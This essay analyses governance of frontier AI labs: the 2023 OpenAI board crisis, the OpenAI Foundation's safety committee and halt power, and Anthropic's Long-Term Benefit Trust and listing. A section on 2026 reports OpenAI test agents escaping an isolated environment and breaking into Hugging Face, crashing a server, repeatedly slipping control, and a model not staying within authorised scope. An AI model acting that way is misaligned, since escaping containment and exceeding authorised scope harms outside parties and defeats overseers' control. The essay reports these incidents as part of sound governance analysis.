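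Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides announced an agreement. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an outside investigation. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board that included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left as directors. A week later, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board.

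### Why the directors gave way

No court overturned the vote, and no shareholder had the power to remove the directors. The directors could have refused every demand, but within days they would probably have controlled a company with few employees.

Employees were free to resign, and California law voids almost all agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. It was paying out its investment over time, so it still held much of the money that OpenAI expected to spend. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could have continued much of the same work.

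A mass resignation is normally hard to organise. An employee who threatens to leave alone risks losing a salary and achieves nothing, so everyone waits to see what the others do. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Employees also had a financial reason to want the crisis over quickly. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company collapsed. It is impossible to say how many people signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board's refusal to explain itself had frightened them.

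In the end the staff did not leave and Microsoft did not have to hire them. The threat was enough.

The directors had little to answer it with. They had no public explanation beyond one sentence about candour, and their interim chief executive was soon trying to bring her predecessor back. In the interview that Transformer transcribes, Toner said the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. They therefore couldn't sound out Microsoft or ask senior staff whom they would follow. The decision was also hard to explain afterwards because some of the evidence had come from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and publishing it would have exposed her.

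Toner also rejected the argument that the directors had a duty to save the company in all circumstances. During the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI warned that the dismissal could destroy the company, and she replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Robison (2023) reported that she later described the warning as an attempt to intimidate. Her answer was defensible under the nonprofit's founding purpose, but it must have confirmed to employees with shares and careers at stake that the directors might let the company collapse.

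### The review and the trial

As part of the agreement, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but never released the report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning any important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

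The summary is limited as evidence because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and because readers cannot check the conclusions against the interviews. But it does not favor Altman entirely, since it confirms that the directors had the right to dismiss him, and its criticism of their haste matches everyone else's account.

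At the 2026 trial, McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", which she listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". In a call shortly after the dismissal, directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and he told them that he could not change his personality, according to people on the call. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not remember saying this.

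All these witnesses have interests in the matter. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley are defending a decision that cost them their seats. But Murati and Sutskever had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so neither was simply loyal to the old board. Sutskever estimated that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him little financial reason to damage the company's chief executive. Murati's and Sutskever's testimony makes it unlikely that a few outside directors invented the complaints.

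The court did not decide whether Altman misled his directors in 2023. Bloomberg Law reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the case went to appeal with its main claims undecided. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so even a verdict on them might not have settled the question about Altman.

### Whether safety was the reason

It is well established that four directors had lost trust in Altman, had the legal power to remove him, and explained themselves badly. Whether he deliberately deceived them is still disputed, as is the part that safety played, although the accounts of safety's part conflict less than they seem to.

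Several people on opposite sides of the dispute have denied that a disagreement over safety led to the dismissal. Shear, the second interim chief executive, asked the directors for their reasons and wrote that they had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision. In December 2023 Toner also described the problem as a lack of trust. She has called press reports linking the dismissal to an alarming research breakthrough known as Q* "totally false", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

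Sutskever grew more worried about Altman as he became convinced that OpenAI was close to AGI. He told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button", according to the opening of the New Yorker article reproduced in ephektikoi's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. At the trial, Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". McCauley said she doubted the board's oversight just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

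These statements are compatible if "safety" can mean either whether a model is dangerous or whether the board can trust what it is told about safety checks. No witness has claimed that the directors dismissed Altman because a particular model was dangerous. But several of the statements they had stopped believing were about safety checks, and they thought they would soon need reliable answers on that subject more than on any other. A board can lose trust in its chief executive's statements about safety without having a view on whether any product is safe. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board cannot accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

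The distinction affected how the dismissal looked from outside. If the directors had cited a dangerous release, employees could have judged the danger for themselves. A general loss of trust is much harder to demonstrate, particularly to people the chief executive has treated well.

### Worthless power or poor preparation

Many observers concluded that the board's control had been nominal. One person quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* said that if the board was "fundamentally powerless", it was probably good to expose this. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments must play an active part.

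If such a power is worthless, a later board that dismisses a popular chief executive will lose even if it has published its evidence and found a good successor. Chief executives will see this and stop worrying about what directors think, because a dismissal would almost certainly be reversed.

The terms of Altman's return are some evidence against so strong a conclusion. Toner pointed out that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, the destruction of the company or Altman's immediate return with a board of his own choosing, and that neither happened. Altman gave up his board seat, accepted an investigation, and had to work with D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. But he was back on the board in less than four months. Most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone, and Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that the new directors lacked the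 safety experience of those they replaced.

According to TIME, investors and clients spent that weekend asking Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Their alarm shows that a board can do great damage by dismissing a chief executive, but it is weaker evidence that a board can use that power to steer a company.

The more hopeful interpretation is that the directors misused a sound power. They might have kept enough of the staff to survive the week if they had had a written explanation ready on Friday, a successor committed to staying and some advance understanding with Microsoft. WilmerHale's findings about haste support this view. If it is right, later boards will hire their own advisers, keep records they can publish and line up successors before they act, and a board that does so will prevail. Chief executives would then have good reason to keep directors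 informed, even though the 2023 attempt failed.

The letter weakens this interpretation, because Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone and still signed. Publishing the evidence would therefore not have been enough by itself. But by Monday they were choosing between Altman's return and the probable loss of the company, and employees who had seen the evidence on Friday might have chosen differently. Preparation also carries a risk of discovery. A board can draft an explanation and interview outside candidates in secret, but it can hardly negotiate with its largest investor or canvass its senior researchers without the chief executive hearing of it.

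Asked in a November 2026 interview whether she would take part in the dismissal again, Toner said "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that hopes for the future should not depend on one person being trustworthy, and argued for structures that involve more people.

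Neither interpretation fits the evidence completely. The dismissal failed because the chief executive could take most of the staff with him, and better preparation by the board would have reduced that advantage without removing it. A later board in the same position will therefore probably fail too, unless it first wins over some of the staff or secures computing power and money from someone who will not side with the chief executive. An order to delay one release should have a better chance of succeeding, because it leaves the chief executive in place and few employees would resign over a postponement of several weeks, especially if the directors could show them the test results behind it.

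## The OpenAI Foundation and its power to halt releases

In October 2025, almost two years after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up direct control of the company's business. It kept the right to choose the commercial company's directors, and a committee of its board kept the power to stop model releases. The committee's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. His testimony is the main public evidence that the power is more than nominal.

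### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI first proposed, in December 2024, that a public benefit corporation run the whole business and that the nonprofit become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, both supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice explains in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings set out her conditions in a statement of no objection. The California Attorney General (2025) put his in a memorandum of understanding, which neither side can end without the other's consent.

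The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the Foundation no longer receives profits above the old cap and no longer has the right to govern AGI once OpenAI has built it. The coalition still judged the outcome much better than the original plan. The Foundation can give orders directly only on safety and security, whereas the old board could give them on any matter. On other matters, the Foundation must work through the directors it appoints.

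The OpenAI Foundation is the only holder of a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them at any time. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or amend its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.

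OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security issues. On these issues, the rule replaces the looser balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. A director who votes to hold back a model therefore does not have to argue that the delay will be profitable in the long run. But the rule binds directors, and employees make many safety decisions without a board vote as they train and test models.

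The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

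The memorandum also requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Such a right would be stronger than a halt power, because managers would have to wait for the committee's answer before acting. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about this contract by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and it has not released the board resolution of September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which actions need approval.

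### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI uses internal rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. As Stokel-Walker describes the process, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release it. The committee can still intervene after that decision.

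The committee's power matters most when management has followed the company's rules and wants to go ahead with a release. For example, a model might be good at finding flaws in software but fall just short of the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards. If the Safety Advisory Group reports this and Altman approves the release, the rules give no further ground for delay, and only the committee can require more safeguards or hold the model back. If the model exceeds that level and lacks the safeguards, management already has to stop it, and the committee may not need to act.

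Kolter referred in his testimony to a "final review", which suggests that managers bring models to the committee before launch. If they always do, the committee is very unlikely to miss a release. But a review at that stage would come too late to catch problems in training and testing.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the text does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker, partly because it mostly covers models offered to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally.

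### The two requests for delay

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times its questions or requests for more data before its final review had also delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but adds that the public lacks details about when and why the committee acted. The quoted passages do not identify the models or give the length of the delays. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both requests may date from before October 2025.

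Even so, the testimony is hard to reconcile with the view that the committee simply approves whatever managers submit. The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. By postponing its final review until the data arrive, the committee can get information it would otherwise lack without having to accuse anyone. Managers also have a reason to submit complete files if they know that an incomplete one will delay them by a week.

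The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee's authority, or because the delays barely affected them. A committee that will ask for two more weeks might not be willing to keep a finished model off the market for six months while competitors sell theirs. Kolter also spoke of requests, so it is unclear whether the committee has ever given an order that managers did not want to obey.

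### Who acted in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee of these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

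No release was pending, so the breach gave the committee reason to require safeguards rather than to halt a launch. Its oversight covers development, so the tests fell within its purpose. If nobody warned the committee, its inaction before the attack is evidence that it was poorly informed, and observers can infer little from it about the committee's willingness to act. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, observers should think much less of it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what the committee learned and when, as Not For Private Gain has asked.

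In August OpenAI paused much of its work on a new model, Astra, which it thought might have a critical level of capability in cyberattacks. The work was to resume only once it met stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, an essay credited to OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later described this as a real competitive disadvantage.

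These accounts attribute the pauses to OpenAI as a whole, and management had its own reasons to order them. The Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level. By September OpenAI also faced an investigation by Bonta's office and a lot of bad publicity. The committee may have asked for the pauses, or managers may have expected it to. But managers might have ordered them even without the committee, so the pauses are weak evidence of its influence.

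Late in September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Of the events of 2026, this came closest to what the halt power is for, because it concerned a release. But it is not clear from the report who inside OpenAI made the decision. The committee may have had nothing to decide if Altman withdrew the model on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If he was ready to release it and the committee refused, this would be the strongest known use of the power. An outsider would need the dates of the group's recommendation, Altman's decision and any response from the committee to tell which happened.

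Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, let its researchers talk openly with safety specialists elsewhere, and keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors.

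The researchers' accounts suggest that management was behind the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the July breach, and he says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with it. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express reported both accounts in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

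OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day. They wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors.

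An outsider cannot judge the dismissals, because OpenAI has not described the further breach and says it keeps individual employment matters private. According to the letter, Balesni had coordinated his outside contacts with board members and executives. A committee of part-time directors needs to talk to people like him to hear of problems that managers do not report. If the dismissals have made employees think these conversations could get them fired, the committee will hear less, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely accurate.

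### What limits the committee

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors were also directors of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation tried to replace OpenAI Group's board in a dispute, most of its directors would be voting on their own seats. Altman, whose decisions as chief executive the Foundation reviews, is one of the nine. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the directors as largely deferring to him.

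OpenAI says it shares directors between the two boards to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some force, because the directors of 2023 knew too little about the company, while people who sit on both boards routinely hear about its products, budgets and plans. But they hear about them in meetings where they are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their duties to each board.

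Several directors also have business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that board decide whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

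A delay would also cost the Foundation money. Its stake in OpenAI Group was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the committee towards speed. A trust without an economic stake would not have that incentive.

The committee also seems to have little staff support. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it had not appointed a chief executive. The hires it announced work on grants and general operations, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff who help oversee OpenAI Group. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

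However, the Foundation has a strong legal right to staff. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide, without charge, the employees, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what it needs. If the committee has no analysts, the Foundation has probably not insisted on them. The Foundation might do better to hire its own, because borrowed employees would have divided loyalties when checking the work of managers they expected to return to.

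The scope of "safety and security" is also unclear. It plainly covers the release of a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law, signing a contract with the Pentagon or dismissing researchers who monitor models. The committee oversees development, so it might be able to stop a dangerous training run. But the strongest measure the memorandum says it can require is halting a release, and a manager could argue that it has no power over models that OpenAI is still training. OpenAI had not released the models that caused the July breach, so this ambiguity affects a kind of danger that has already occurred. The ambiguity also protects the committee's reputation if it stays silent.

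Critics disagree about how much control these limits leave the nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. He said this before Kolter testified, and the two formal requests are some evidence against his claim. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the agreement, concedes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI has complied with the clause on the halt power, but lists potential breaches of the clauses on staff support and on considering only the mission. OpenAI maintains that it has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

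### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

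In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He called these numbers subjective and imprecise. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining the board he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that he wanted the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

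Few directors could evaluate a technical safety argument as well as Christiano can, so the committee should depend less on what managers tell it. Managers may also expect more resistance from the committee because he has said publicly that the danger is acute. If he resigned in protest, his resignation would attract wide attention.

The balance of votes on the Foundation's board changed much less. Nine of its eleven directors still serve on OpenAI Group's board as well. The attorneys general had required that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said that one of the Foundation's directors would "transition" to that role, and California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean that one of the shared directors had to leave OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI instead added a new director and kept all nine shared directors.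 Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board, and *OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment, made about six weeks before the deadline, as meeting the requirement.

### The attorneys general as a backstop

If the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle step in, because they can enforce the duties of a charity's directors. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet it twice a year. The Foundation must also give the office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of the Class N rights.

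On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July breach and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings did not give him the information he needed.

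OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A state could bring such claims against a business that no charity controlled. They differ from a charity-law action against the controlling charity itself, like the one Pennsylvania's attorney general has brought against the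 trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey. If Bonta wins, a judge may impose safeguards that the committee could have required months earlier. The lawsuit may still help the committee, because the state could use managers' refusal of its requests as evidence.

Fifteen states have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Economic Security Project describes a letter in which a coalition of campaigners asked Bonta to examine, before OpenAI lists its shares, whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight.

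*Musk v. Altman* did not clarify the Foundation's rights, because the verdict was based on Musk's delay in suing. Outsiders can learn more about the committee from the testimony than from the verdict.

OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and it had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in early September. The coalition asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security", state what staff the committee has and explain when it has delayed a model. The memorandum requires none of these details, so a report could comply with it without revealing anything new about the committee's record.

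### What a listing would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not automatically end the Class N rights, because they last as long as the Foundation holds the shares. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contractual right of approval will survive. A listing might also make public the contract that gives the committee this right, since American securities rules generally require companies to file material contracts with the prospectus.

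New shareholders would make it somewhat easier to remove directors. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%. The others would then need about 86% of their votes, and fewer still if OpenAI Group sold new shares in a listing. Even then, they could remove only three of its nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the successors.

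The greater risk to these rights is that the Foundation itself agrees to lose them. Its board may give up the Class N shares, or accept weaker terms because investors want them. Bonta's office would have 21 days' notice of an amendment that materially reduced the Class N rights, and could go to court if it thought the directors were breaching their duties. Unless the board changes first, nine of the eleven people voting on such a proposal would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

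## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after its stock-market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it cannot halt a release. It also owns nothing that would lose value if Anthropic delayed a product. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders took a majority of the general shareholder vote. The trustees and the people who run the company now share the power to fill the board.

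### The design of 2023

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was to elect its first director in 2023. In the intervening period, the company worked with outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust.

Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. A dangerous AI system could harm the general public, who cannot negotiate terms with the company as customers, workers and suppliers can. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' returns first. Public benefit corporation status allows directors to consider the public as well, but does not remove that incentive. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that would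 elect directors without seeking a profit.

The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The Trust received a special class of stock, Class T. The number of directors the Trust could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic also created a board seat for its newer investors to fill.

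Anthropic said it started gradually because it wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement and thought a young company worked best with few parties to consult. It expected trustees to focus on extreme events, not on daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they would make sure that Anthropic's leaders had reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

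The short terms are a weakness, because a trustee who wants to confront the company presumably needs the votes of more cautious colleagues to stay on for another year.

### Trustees and directors since 2023

The first trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The Trust then had three members until Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

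In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, to the Trust. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later in the year and told Anthropic that much would depend on "the institutions we build around" AI. Shah still chairs the Trust.

Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke have all worked in or around large public institutions, but none of them is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees can take technical advice, and Bernanke has more experience than most people in making unpopular decisions in a crisis. But if managers and the company's safety staff disagreed about a test result, the trustees would probably need someone else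 to tell them who was right.

The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the fourth in April 2026, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

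The trustees could probably have used their full appointment power much earlier. A Longterm Wiki entry, which an AI model checked against an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024. If that is right, the Trust took about 17 months to use the power, although it only needed to find suitable people. Good directors are hard to recruit, and the trustees may have preferred to wait for the right ones. Still, a trust that takes this long to fill a seat when there is no crisis would struggle to find four new directors in a week.

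Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. His resignation ended the Trust's majority, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, Dario Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed about almost anything except his own position.

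### Five classes of stock

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to give its co-founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. The public version, which Anthropic filed on 26 October, provides for five classes of stock.

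| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors; generally no other votes | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Full |
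| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |

Class F consists of a single share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still with the company has one vote on how to use it, and a majority decides. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and chair of its board, need the support of two of the other five founders to form a majority.

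Public shareholders have votes, though the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that they would have no voice in how the company is run. All the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote, so their holders cannot win a general vote that Founder LLC opposes. The founders also own some of those shares, and each held more than 240 million at the end of September.

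Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they want control for the money. The promise does not address the more ordinary danger that people who have spent years building a product will underestimate its risks, which the Trust exists partly to correct.

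Class N keeps large business partners from voting, but they can still have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so any board planning a drastic step will have to consider its suppliers. But Anthropic also has $131 billion on hand, so its board, unlike OpenAI's, would not have to worry about an investor withholding the next payment during a dispute with the chief executive.

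### Who fills the seven seats

According to the prospectus cover, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Readers could easily conclude from this that the Trust fills four of the seven seats by itself, as it did before the listing.

La Nación's report on the filing, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives a different count, with the Trust and the other shareholders each electing three directors. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which La Nación expects the founders to control.

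The two descriptions are compatible. The seventh director can count as a Class T director because the Trust makes the nomination, and the word "generally" allows for the committee's consent. The more detailed account is therefore probably correct, and the Trust's majority depends on agreement with the founders about the seventh director.

| Seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
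| Three | The Trust elects and removes | The Trust elects and removes |
| One, vacant in early October 2026 | The Trust elects and removes | The Trust nominates; the nominating committee must consent to appointment and removal |
| Two | Common shareholders elect | Class A and Class F holders elect, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| One | Preferred shareholders (earlier investors) elect | Class A and Class F holders elect, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |

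Before the listing, the trustees could have filled Kreps's seat on their own. If that seat is the one that now requires consent, the vacancy significantly weakened the Trust.

Stock-exchange rules normally require a listed company to have independent directors on its nominating committee. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's formal power over the board therefore lets a founder help decide whether the Trust gets its fourth director.

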